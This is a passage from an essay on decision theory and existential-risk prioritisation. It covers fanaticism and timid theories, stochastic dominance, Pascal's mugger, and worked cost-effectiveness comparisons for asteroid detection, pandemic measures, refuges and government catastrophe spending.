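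Beckstead and Thomas argue in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory has one of three problems. A reckless theory accepts the conclusion, so for any sure benefit, a tiny chance of a vast enough one is better. A timid theory rejects at least one of the exchanges, so at some point a slightly smaller chance isn't worth taking, however large the benefit. A theory that denies step 2 allows each option in a long series to be better than the one before it although the last isn't better than the first.

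Beckstead and Thomas describe the same problem for harms, the version more relevant to extinction. A reckless theory implies that we should accept a guaranteed disaster to avoid a tiny chance of a much worse one. A timid theory implies that, at some point, we should accept the risk of a disaster of any size in place of the risk of a smaller one, provided that the larger disaster is slightly less likely.

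Economists often assume a timid theory in which utility, the measure of value that goes into the calculation, has an upper and a lower limit. Each additional happy life then adds less utility as the total approaches the upper limit. Kosonen gives several examples of what this would mean:

- Saving some very large number of people for certain would be better than saving any larger number with a probability just below one.
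- A coin toss decides between creating many unhappy lives and giving someone a lollipop. It might be worth making the number of unhappy lives vastly larger in order to give out two lollipops instead of one, because near the lower limit extra unhappy lives hardly count.
- How much good an action does could depend on ancient history. If humanity's past was very good, total value may already be near the upper limit, and creating many more happy lives now would add little utility.

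These drawbacks seem at least as bad as paying the mugger, and they would arise in choices that involve no tiny probabilities. But the case for fanaticism relies on our making thousands of exchanges, and we may be less sure of the last one than of the first.

### Stochastic dominance

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney proposes instead that an option is permissible unless another option stochastically dominates it. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of value, and a better chance of reaching at least one level. For example, suppose one ticket pays $1 if a coin lands heads, and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The second ticket dominates the first because both give you a 50% chance of winning at least $1, but only the second gives you any chance of winning $2.

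On its own, this rule allows too much. A 50% chance of saving 1,000 people doesn't dominate a 51% chance of saving ten, because the second option is slightly more likely to save at least one person. Tarsney's solution is to include our uncertainty about how much value the universe already contains.

Suppose an action has a 50% chance of saving two lives and a 50% chance of causing one death. For any total number of lives, the action helps us reach that total if we would otherwise fall one or two short and the action succeeds. It makes us miss the total if we would otherwise have just reached it and the action fails. If we are so uncertain that each number near the total has about a one-in-1,000 chance of being the outcome without the action, the action adds about 0.5 × 2/1,000, or one in 1,000, to the chance of reaching the total, and subtracts about 0.5 × 1/1,000, or one in 2,000. If this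 holds for every total, the action dominates doing nothing.

In Tarsney's example, where a person is 95% sure that the total from other sources lies within a range of 1,000 lives, dominance and expected value set almost the same threshold in ordinary cases. If an action has a 50% chance of losing a life and a smaller chance of saving two, expected value favours it when the smaller chance is above 25%, and dominance requires it above about 25.2%. If the action might instead save 2,000 lives, expected value favours it above 0.025%, but dominance requires it only above about 0.3%, so a person has much more freedom to refuse a long shot.

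We might have to choose between saving one life for certain and taking a gamble with a tiny chance of securing an astronomically large future. Saving the life improves our chance of reaching a particular total by the probability that we would otherwise fall exactly one life short. If our uncertainty about the total covers about a billion lives, that probability is around one in a billion for totals near the middle of the range. The gamble can't improve our chance of reaching any total by more than its chance of success. If that chance is far below one in a billion, the gamble can't dominate, however large the future would be.

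Tarsney thinks our actual uncertainty is much greater, which would lower this limit. The telescope's one chance in two million would therefore be above the limit even on his cautious figure, if the future is large enough. Bostrom's reduction in risk of 10⁻²⁰, with its 1% chance of an enormous future, might not be. Tarsney doesn't intend the limit as a general threshold, because it changes with the alternatives and with what we don't know. The limit also doesn't distinguish between the asteroid and gray goo.

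It is odd that our ignorance of distant galaxies should affect whether we must build a telescope. Wilkinson uses a similar oddity to argue for fanaticism. Suppose a woman rejects a particular long shot whenever she knows how much value the rest of the world contains. If she is very uncertain about how well people lived in ancient India, the long shot may dominate her other option, in which case she should accept it. Yet she knows she would reject it if she learned the truth about ancient India, whatever that truth was. A fanatic would avoid this by accepting the long shot whether or not she knew the truth.

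But Kosonen shows that two of the principles behind this kind of argument together imply that fanaticism is false. One is stochastic dominance. The other says, roughly, that you shouldn't prefer an option if you know you would stop preferring it whatever you learned. Anyone who accepts both must therefore give up another assumption the argument needs, that value we can't affect makes no difference to how we should choose.

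### Small differences between large probabilities

In his later paper, Tarsney argues that the debate has focused on the wrong kind of choice. When you vote, your candidate usually has a fair chance of winning whether or not you take part, and your vote changes that chance only slightly. Similarly, if the risk of extinction is 19% and a precaution lowers it to 18.9999%, both probabilities are too large to ignore, and only the difference between them is small.

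Someone who objects to giving up large, certain benefits for tiny chances of far larger ones should object here too. To do so, she needs a general form of anti-fanaticism, on which some sure improvement is always better than moving a small enough amount of probability from a bad outcome to a good one, however much better the good outcome is. Tarsney shows that this principle gives her cyclic preferences.

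To see how, imagine a draw with only three equally likely tickets. You begin with four happy years ahead of you whichever ticket comes up. Each trade gives you an extra year in every case but takes away four years if one particular ticket comes up:

| | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 years | 4 years | 4 years |
| After the first trade | 1 year | 5 years | 5 years |
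| After the second trade | 2 years | 2 years | 6 years |
| After the third trade | 3 years | 3 years | 3 years |

You start with four years and end up with three for certain. Nobody would have to accept these trades, since a one-in-three chance is not small. But the same pattern works with a million tickets. You would start with 1,000,001 years, and each trade would add a year for certain in exchange for a one-in-a-million chance of losing 1,000,001 years. A person who always prefers the sure improvement at those odds would accept all million trades and end with 1,000,000 years, although she would prefer what she had at the start.

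Besides anti-fanaticism, the proof assumes only that preferences shouldn't go round in a circle, that a certain better outcome is preferable to a certain worse one, and that any outcome could be at least slightly better. Tarsney thinks the first of these three is the easiest to deny, though still very hard. If someone ignores only differences in probability below 10⁻¹⁵, the circle needs at least 10¹⁵ steps, so nobody is likely to lead her all the way round it.

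Limited utility and tail discounting avoid the circle because they don't always rank the sure improvement higher. Both can require someone to give up a lot for a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction. A rule can avoid ever requiring this, but only by producing circular preferences.

None of this shows that fanaticism is true. Tarsney can get even a weak form of it from the same series of trades only by assuming that we can rank every pair of options, which he doubts. He prefers a middle position on which a person may have no preference between a sure benefit and a tiny reduction in risk. She can choose the sure benefit many times, as long as she remembers her earlier choices and stops before the last trade. This might allow a donor to choose malaria nets over preventing extinction, but it wouldn't allow her to value removing the asteroid risk more than removing an equal risk from gray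 goo, because both would give her the same chances of the same outcomes.

### Mugger and Moonshot

Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, doubts that such numbers tell us everything we need to know. He compares two offers:

- **Mugger.** A shifty man promises that, in return for your pocket change, he will use a magic spell to save a quadrillion people in another dimension.
- **Moonshot.** A warlord is withholding medicine that would save millions of children. In return for your pocket change, she promises to release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days' time.

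Kaczmarek would refuse the mugger's offer but accept the warlord's, and he thinks many people would do the same. He stipulates that the two offers have the same expected value, so expected value can't explain why we should treat them differently.

But the offers don't have the same stakes, so equal expected value requires unequal probabilities. Suppose the warlord has ten million children at her mercy, and the chance that it snows and she keeps her word is one in 100,000. Her offer then saves an expected 100 lives. The mugger's offer saves as many only if the chance that he is telling the truth is one in ten trillion, which is a hundred million times smaller. Someone who ignores probabilities below one in a billion would accept the warlord's offer and reject the mugger's. (Kaczmarek also says that we find the two outcomes about equally credible, but then their expected values would be very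 different.) So the comparison, as it stands, is not a counterexample to treating risks alike when they have the same probability and stakes.

The mugger could instead promise to save the same ten million children, also with a probability of one in 100,000. This version is difficult to judge fairly, because hardly anyone would think a stranger's magic that likely to work. If we still want to refuse him, it may just be because we can't believe the probability is that high.

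Kaczmarek's own explanation is that magic, unlike snow, is outlandish. If a man saved people in another dimension with a spell, we would have to change our understanding of the world. We wouldn't have to if a fair coin landed heads ten times in a row, even though the chance of that is only one in 1,024. Kaczmarek first proposes that we may ignore any possibility far enough from our best understanding of how the world works.

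He then finds a problem with this. Suppose you think two theories of physics are equally likely, and a device in your garage would destroy the world if the first is true but do nothing if the second is. Under the second theory, the disaster is extremely far-fetched. If you average over both theories, it may still seem far-fetched enough to ignore, even though turning on the device has a 50% chance of killing everyone.

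So he revises the principle. A possibility is outlandish only if we scarcely believe any of the theories that allow it, and those theories together receive a tiny share of our credence. We may ignore such possibilities, though we don't have to. The warlord's snow fits theories we already accept, so we have to calculate its expected value. The mugger can no longer win by raising his offer, because he will eventually have to promise something that conflicts with our understanding of what anyone can do.

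Gray goo probably isn't outlandish in this sense. Bacteria already copy themselves, and a machine that did the same wouldn't overturn physics. The simulation hypothesis might be outlandish to someone who thinks it almost impossible, but not to Chalmers, who gives it a probability of about 25%.

The revised principle also brings back a threshold, since we have to decide how small a share of our credence counts as tiny. We also need to know which theories to group together when we apply it. If we give each of a thousand strange theories a probability of one in a million, their combined probability could be as high as one in a thousand.

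Ordinary and outlandish risks still differ in how they add up. Suppose one button kills everyone if a random number generator picks one particular number out of a million, and another kills everyone if a strange theory, to which we give a one-in-a-million probability, is true. The danger from the first button adds up with every press, as it does with Parfit's reactor components. Pressing the second a million times is no more dangerous than pressing it once, because the theory is either true or false. This is a good reason to worry more about an ordinary risk that we will face repeatedly. But for a single press the two buttons are equally dangerous, and it is hard to see why the people who might die should mind one less than the other.

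## Do equally probable risks deserve equal resources?

Suppose three catastrophes each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing all eight billion people this century. The expected toll of each is 800,000 deaths, so anyone who considers one of them should consider all three. But dividing a budget among them also requires knowing what difference the money would make to each.

Suppose a $100 million programme would halve the first risk, reducing its probability by one in 20,000 and saving an expected 400,000 lives at $250 each. The best programme against the second risk would cost $10 billion and reduce that risk by only a tenth, saving an expected 80,000 lives at $125,000 each. The third risk has no known remedy.

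| Risk (each 1 in 10,000) | Cost of best programme | Probability removed | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $100 million | 1 in 20,000 | 400,000 | $250 |
| Second | $10 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | $125,000 |
| Third | No known remedy | 0 | 0 | – |

The calculation behind the table is

expected lives saved per dollar = (probability removed × lives at stake) / cost

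If a programme might itself cause a catastrophe, we should first subtract the probability it adds.

To decide whether either programme deserves priority, we have to compare it with other uses of the money. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) uses malaria bed nets as its benchmark, at about $4,000 per life saved. The first programme is 16 times as cost-effective as bed nets, and the second is about 1/31 as cost-effective.

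If we count future people and extinction would prevent 10¹⁴ lives, the first programme saves a life for two cents and the second for $10, so both are far more cost-effective than bed nets. The first is still 500 times as cost-effective as the second. Thorstad's model might lower the number of lives, but it would do so equally for both programmes and leave this ratio unchanged. Larger stakes can therefore justify spending more on extinction risks as a whole, but they don't affect how we should divide the money among equally probable ones.

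### Diminishing returns

The first programme becomes more expensive per life saved as it expands. Suppose each further $100 million halves what remains of the first risk. The second $100 million then saves 200,000 expected lives at $500 each, the third saves 100,000 at $1,000 each, and the cost per life keeps doubling. The fifth costs $4,000 per life, the same as bed nets. The tenth costs $128,000 per life, slightly more than the programme against the second risk, so the money would then be better spent on the second risk.

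A donor with $300 million who cares only about expected lives should therefore spend it all on the first risk, which would save 700,000. If she gave each risk $100 million, she would save 400,000 lives from the first, at most 800 from the second (assuming that 1% of the money buys 1% of the benefit) and none from the third. The equal split would save almost 300,000 fewer expected lives.

Asteroid searches show how quickly returns can fall. NASA began its Spaceguard Survey in 1996. By 2012 it had cost $71 million, and astronomers had tracked more than 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across and, over 99% of the sky, all of those at least ten kilometres across. Greaves and MacAskill estimate what this achieved using three numbers:

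- Before the survey, the chance that an asteroid of ten kilometres or more would hit the Earth within a century was about one in 1.5 million.
- Such an impact would have a 1% chance of causing human extinction.
- If astronomers saw the asteroid coming, attempts to deflect it and to prepare for the impact would reduce the chance of extinction by 5%.

Multiplying these gives about a one in three billion chance that the survey saved humanity. With 10¹⁴ future lives at stake, it saved each expected life for about $2,000, half what it costs to save a life with bed nets. On Greaves and MacAskill's preferred estimate of 10²⁴ future lives, every $100 would have saved 500 million expected lives. But if we count only the eight billion people alive today, the survey saved fewer than three expected lives, at about $27 million each.

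The 1% and 5% come from *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, a working draft by Newberry (2021). He calls the 5% a placeholder because there is little evidence about whether people could stop such an asteroid. The asteroid that NASA has since deflected was only about 150 metres across, and one ten kilometres across would have roughly 300,000 times the volume. Newberry estimates that the searches had cost $600 million by about 2019. At that price, with 10¹⁴ future lives, each life saved costs $18,000, and bed nets are the better choice.

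Most of the benefit to people alive today comes from detecting asteroids between one and ten kilometres across, whose impact most of humanity would survive. Newberry estimates that such an impact has a one-in-5,000 chance of happening per century and would kill 1.9 billion people. If a warning gives a one-in-20 chance of preventing those deaths, the $600 million saved an expected 19,000 lives, at about $31,600 each.

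The searches so far have lowered the estimated chance of a ten-kilometre impact this century from one in 1.5 million to one in 150 million. Finding the remaining asteroids might cost another $1.2 billion. Since the risk is a hundred times smaller and the search about 17 times as expensive, the new search is about 1,700 times worse value than the early survey under Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions. For the smaller asteroids, Newberry estimates a cost of $75,000 per life saved, but he assumes that the new search would remove nearly all the remaining risk. With the same one-in-20 chance as before, the cost is $1.5 million.

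A charity might still do well by persuading a government to pay for the search. Tan (2022), in *Shallow Report on Asteroids*, estimates that lobbying for asteroid defence is about twice as cost-effective as one of GiveWell's top charities. He calls the estimate shallow, and the result surprised him.

### Measures against several risks

Some precautions work against many catastrophes at once. Suppose a $5 billion reserve of food would cut each of the three risks by a tenth. If we count only the first risk, the reserve would save 80,000 expected lives at $62,500 each. If we count all three, it would save 240,000 at about $20,800 each. It would also give people some protection from the third catastrophe, which nobody knows how to prevent.

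We can't add up the benefits of several programmes, however, because each leaves fewer lives for the others to save. If the $100 million programme has already halved the first risk, the food reserve saves only 40,000 lives from that risk, and its overall cost rises to $25,000 per life saved.

Shulman and Thornley give a similar example in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered germ infects more than a thousand people this decade, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe. The overall risk is 1%. Safer research would halve the first probability, and monitoring sewage and rivers for new germs would halve the second. Either measure alone lowers the risk to 0.5%, and both together lower it to 0.25%, so whichever comes second achieves half as much as it would have alone.

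### Research on the third risk

If nobody can reduce the third risk, the donor may still want to fund research into ways of reducing it. Suppose a $10 million study has a 1% chance of discovering a programme as good as the one against the first risk. Its expected benefit is 1% of 400,000 lives, or 4,000. If the study succeeds, the programme will cost another $100 million, which adds $1 million to the expected cost. The total is $11 million, or $2,750 per life, so the study is better value than bed nets even though it will almost certainly find nothing.

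If the study had only one chance in a thousand of success, it would cost about $25,000 per life saved. That would make it less cost-effective than bed nets but still five times as cost-effective as the programme against the second risk. A risk with no remedy can therefore deserve money before a risk with an expensive remedy.

Greaves and MacAskill use this point to answer people who doubt that we can do anything useful about the distant future. Even if every existing programme is poor value, research might help by finding a better one, provided that later governments or donors act on the results. They also suggest that a government could invest money in a fund and spend it once a good opportunity appears. Each year a later government might misuse the fund, but the investment returns could compensate for that risk.

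### Munthe's black hole

After each disappointing study, we can make the same argument for another one, that everyone's life is at stake and we still know very little. In *The Black Hole Challenge*, Munthe (2019) worries that there may be no good answer to when we should stop, and that existential risks would then absorb all our time and money.

In ordinary decisions we also act before we know everything. A regulator who licenses a new drug asks for certain kinds of evidence and then decides, although another trial would always tell her a little more. Where she stops may be somewhat arbitrary, but patients need a decision. Munthe thinks this reason for stopping fails when a mistake could destroy everything of value, because it is hard to see how deciding could be more important than making sure.

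The philosopher Christian Munthe calls what we give up for safety the price of precaution. It includes the money we spend, any new risks we create while investigating and the benefits we delay or lose. Daniel Steel, another philosopher, requires us to achieve any chosen level of safety while giving up as little as possible. Munthe objects that this doesn't help us choose the level, so we could give up everything we have for safety and still meet Steel's requirement.

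In reply to an earlier version of this challenge, the mathematician Olle Häggström said that he and others who worry about existential risk want only a moderate amount of investigation. Munthe asks what justifies the moderation. If the possible loss is so terrible that even a vague chance of it is urgent, then by the same reasoning, moderate efforts seem insufficient.

His first answer relies on a "good enough" option. Suppose a new crop would let farmers use less pesticide but might damage wild plants. We could plant it now, never plant it, or study it first for a few months to many years. If five years of study would be good enough, planting it sooner is irresponsible, and every further year of study becomes much harder to justify.

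It is hard to decide what counts as good enough. A compromise between the most and least cautious options is an unreliable standard, because the options may all be excellent or all be terrible. If people already lived for 300 years, for example, they would have little reason to accept new dangers for the sake of another hundred. And when one option might prevent extinction, the enormous stakes would push any compromise towards spending everything. Munthe therefore prefers a fixed standard, under which we wouldn't have to abandon clean water or the fight against antibiotic resistance to pay for a possible escape into space, but he admits that nobody has worked out what that standard should be.

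His second answer is to set limits before we begin, such as a date or a budget at which the work will end unless it has met certain conditions. This is a practical solution because people are often reluctant to start a huge project with no clear end, and once they have started one, they often keep finding reasons to continue. Without limits, they may do nothing about an existential risk and far too much about a lesser one.

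Munthe slightly prefers this second answer, because a practical limit can be partly arbitrary as long as it is in a sensible place, while a theory of what is good enough has to justify its standard. Setting a practical limit is a reasonable way to run a research programme, but it doesn't fully answer the challenge, because when the money runs out, somebody will propose a second programme and we will need a reason to refuse.

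Diminishing returns sometimes provide that reason. If each $100 million halves the first risk and only people alive today count, spending on that risk beats spending on bed nets up to $400 million. If 10²⁴ future lives also count, the limit rises to about $5.1 billion. The stakes are more than a hundred trillion times larger, but the justified budget is only about 13 times larger, because repeated halving leaves very little risk to remove.

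The result would be different if returns fell more slowly. Suppose that beyond $400 million, every tenfold increase in total spending made the next dollar a hundred times less effective. The larger stakes would then justify spending about $4.5 quadrillion, far more than the world produces in a year. Munthe's problem is therefore most serious when we don't know how quickly returns fall, as is likely for the risks we understand least.

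### Shulman and Thornley's case for government spending

Governments already have a way to limit safety spending, which is to ask how much their citizens would pay for it. Shulman and Thornley apply this method to nuclear wars, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would kill at least five billion people. They start from Toby Ord's estimates for the next century, which are 5% for a full-scale nuclear war, 3% for an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics and 10% for one from AI. Together, these make about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade. This gives the average American about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times her chance of dying in a road accident.

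They propose a set of precautions for the United States, including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring for new germs and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade, an estimate based partly on the Biden administration's budget request for 2023, and to lower the risk of catastrophe by at least a tenth of a percentage point. The rest is arithmetic:

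1. A catastrophe that kills five billion of at most nine billion people gives each person at least a 5/9 chance of dying. Lowering its probability by 0.1 percentage points therefore saves about 181,500 expected American lives.
2. The US Department of Transportation values a life at between about $7 million and $16.5 million when it assesses safety measures. At the lowest figure, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
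3. If the government pays at the start and the benefit comes ten years later, discounting at 7% a year reduces this to $646 billion.
4. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Their share is worth about $517 billion, still more than the cost.

Shulman and Thornley's best guess is that the precautions would lower the risk by half a percentage point. If we use that figure, value each life at a more typical $11.8 million and apply a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

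The least certain number is the reduction in risk, which rests on judgement rather than measurement. They ask us to imagine a huge collection of worlds that resemble ours as far as we can tell, and they find it plausible that the precautions would prevent a catastrophe in at least one world in a thousand, a reduction of at least 0.1 percentage points. On their most cautious assumptions, the programme would not be worthwhile for Americans now alive if it lowered the risk by less than about 0.08 percentage points.

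Their case for the pandemic measures is stronger because it doesn't depend on the risk of an unprecedented disaster. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than these measures would cost.

The programme costs more per life saved than bed nets. Reducing a risk to five billion people by 0.1 percentage points saves an expected five million lives worldwide, at about $80,000 each, or $16,000 with the more optimistic reduction. A donor who wants to save as many people as possible now should still choose bed nets, which save a life for $4,000, though a government that values its own citizens' lives at $7 million each should fund the precautions.

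The same is true of our second programme. Removing a 1-in-100,000 chance that everyone dies saves 3,300 American lives in expectation, worth about $23 billion before discounting, so the US government could sensibly pay $10 billion for it. But if the total risk were one in a million, removing a tenth of it would save only 33 American lives in expectation, worth about $230 million. Even eliminating it would be worth about $2.3 billion. Shulman and Thornley's argument therefore supports large budgets for catastrophes with a probability of several per cent, and much smaller ones for gray goo.

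### Does the longtermist argument ask too much?

Shulman and Thornley don't want governments to justify such spending by the value of all future generations. Many people deny that it would be an overwhelming loss if those generations never existed. A government that accepted this claim would also have to demand extreme sacrifices from people today for minute reductions in existential risk. It might have to raise taxes, cut pensions and medical care, and pay scientists large salaries to stay away from slightly dangerous research. Voters would soon remove a government that tried this.

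This shows that an elected government can't use the argument about future generations as a budget rule. The argument could still be true, since a true moral claim can be very demanding. Shulman and Thornley think this matters little in practice, because the ordinary calculation already justifies the best precautions, and the extra ones that only a longtermist would buy achieve much less. They support this with a provisional sketch of where different programmes might fall, so the claim is plausible but unproven.

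Shulman and Thornley make one important exception for refuges, in which a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild civilisation. Refuges would protect few of the people now alive but might save the whole human future. Shulman and Thornley would let governments pay for them to the extent that citizens want to help future generations. If each American were willing to contribute $5 a year, such projects would have $1.65 billion a year. In their view, longtermists could try to persuade people to contribute more, but should not press governments to spend more than the public will support.

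### Saving lives or protecting the future

The priority a refuge deserves depends on what the funder wants to achieve. Suppose a refuge costs $1 billion, holds 10,000 people and would certainly keep them alive through the third catastrophe. The chance that anybody will need it is one in 10,000, so it saves one expected life in the catastrophe, for $1 billion. If the survivors would found a civilisation with 10¹⁴ future lives, it also saves an expected ten billion of those, at ten cents each. A funder who wants to minimise expected deaths in the catastrophe should rank the refuge last, while one who wants to protect humanity's long-term potential might rank it near the top.

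The two aims can also lead people to prioritise different catastrophes. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5%, but the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at only 0.1%. Preventing nuclear war is therefore an excellent way to save lives, but someone who cares mainly about the distant future may prefer to work on AI or engineered diseases.

Beckstead (2015) thinks people often exaggerate this conflict. In *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks*, he explains why the Open Philanthropy Project worked on disasters that might kill hundreds of millions of people as well as those that might kill everyone. The smaller disasters are much more likely, except perhaps in the case of AI, and civilisation might never fully recover from one.

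Some invented numbers illustrate his argument. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a pandemic that kills 500 million people and a one in 10,000 chance of one that kills everyone. The smaller pandemic causes five million expected deaths and the larger one 800,000, so a funder who wants to save lives should worry more about the smaller one. If civilisation would have a 1% chance of never recovering from the smaller pandemic, then that pandemic has a one in 10,000 chance of ruining the long-term future, the same as the larger one. If the chance of no recovery is only 0.1%, the larger pandemic is ten times as great a threat to the long-term future.

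Nobody knows which of these figures is closer to the truth. Beckstead points out that the scientific and social progress of the past few centuries is unprecedented, and that scholars disagree about what caused it. The economic historian Joel Mokyr credits Europe's unusual scientific culture, which a disaster might destroy. The historian David Christian thinks some form of industrialisation was almost inevitable, so survivors could presumably industrialise again.

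Past disasters offer limited guidance. The two world wars and the 1918 flu each killed about 5% or less of the world's people. The Black Death killed a much larger share, but it came before the period of rapid progress. Beckstead thinks recovery is considerably more likely than not, but he isn't confident enough to ignore the smaller disasters. His argument gives a funder who cares only about the distant future a good reason to work on both kinds of disaster.

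### Fairness

Some people who agree on the aim would still object to ranking programmes by expected value. Suppose a hundred people have a fatal disease, and treating them all would cost $100 million. That is $1 million per life, 4,000 times as much as the programme against the first risk. But each patient will certainly die without treatment, while the other programme lowers each person's chance of dying by only one in 20,000. If we compare people's claims one at a time instead of adding them up, each patient has a far stronger claim than anyone else.

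Thorstad says one could object to the case for reducing existential risk by questioning whether different people's claims can be added up. He also mentions that people's rights and the duty to repair past wrongs might take priority over any duty to improve the distant future. For example, a country that has harmed its neighbour may owe it compensation even if the money would save more expected lives elsewhere.

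These objections may give us reason to pay for the treatment or the compensation first. They give little reason to divide money equally among the three extinction risks, because the same eight billion people face all of them. Nobody gets less than her share of protection when we spend the whole budget on the cheapest remedy. But if the first catastrophe threatened only Europe and the second only Africa, someone could reasonably complain that a ranking by cost leaves Africans unprotected merely because their danger costs more to remove.

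Shulman and Thornley's method raises its own fairness problem. A government that uses it will pay $7 million to save one of its own citizens, although the same money could save about 1,750 people from malaria abroad. They mention a case for counting foreign lives too, which would make the precautions even more worthwhile. But a government that gave foreign lives equal weight in all its spending would also have to justify funding these precautions before bed nets.

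### Who decides what is at stake?

Cremer and Kemp complain that a small and unrepresentative group has decided what counts as an existential catastrophe. Under the definition they criticise, nuclear extinction is an existential catastrophe, and so is a future in which people live sustainably and equally for a billion years but make no major technological progress. They doubt that most people would agree. Fewer than a quarter of the philosophers in one survey accepted consequentialism, the view that only an act's consequences determine whether it is right, and the particular theory behind the largest estimates must have even fewer followers.

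This affects the formula because someone has to choose the number for the lives or value at stake. A person who hopes that technology will transform humanity may see a ban on dangerous research as a threat to everything that matters, while another may see it as protection. The two may rank the same programmes differently even if they accept the same probabilities and costs. Cremer and Kemp want the public to help decide, through surveys and organised discussion, which risks are worth taking. They accept that people will agree more about extinction than about which futures are desirable.

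Shulman and Thornley's approach meets part of this demand, since it uses what citizens are willing to pay. But consent is a limited guide to extinction risks. Foreigners and future generations would also benefit from what Americans spend, yet they cannot vote on it. Public opinion also depends on how the question is framed. In one survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, the share of people who thought extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction rose from 23% to 50% when researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences.

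### Shared vulnerabilities

Cremer and Kemp also object to dividing catastrophes into neat categories and concentrating on those that look existential, because they think we understand society and the Earth too poorly to know which disasters would do permanent damage. They mention researchers who ask which vital systems might fail and what makes people vulnerable when they do, instead of listing threats such as asteroids and pandemics. For example, an asteroid, a nuclear war and a volcanic eruption could all ruin harvests, so all three would be less dangerous if people could produce food without sunlight.

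Ranking each threat separately can easily undervalue such a measure. The $5 billion food reserve costs $62,500 per life if we consider only one of our three risks. If it helped just as much against twenty such risks, it would cost $3,125 per life, less than bed nets. Expected value gives the right answer if we add up all the benefits, but analysts can add only the ones they have thought of. Every estimate therefore leaves out the help a reserve would give in a disaster that nobody has listed.
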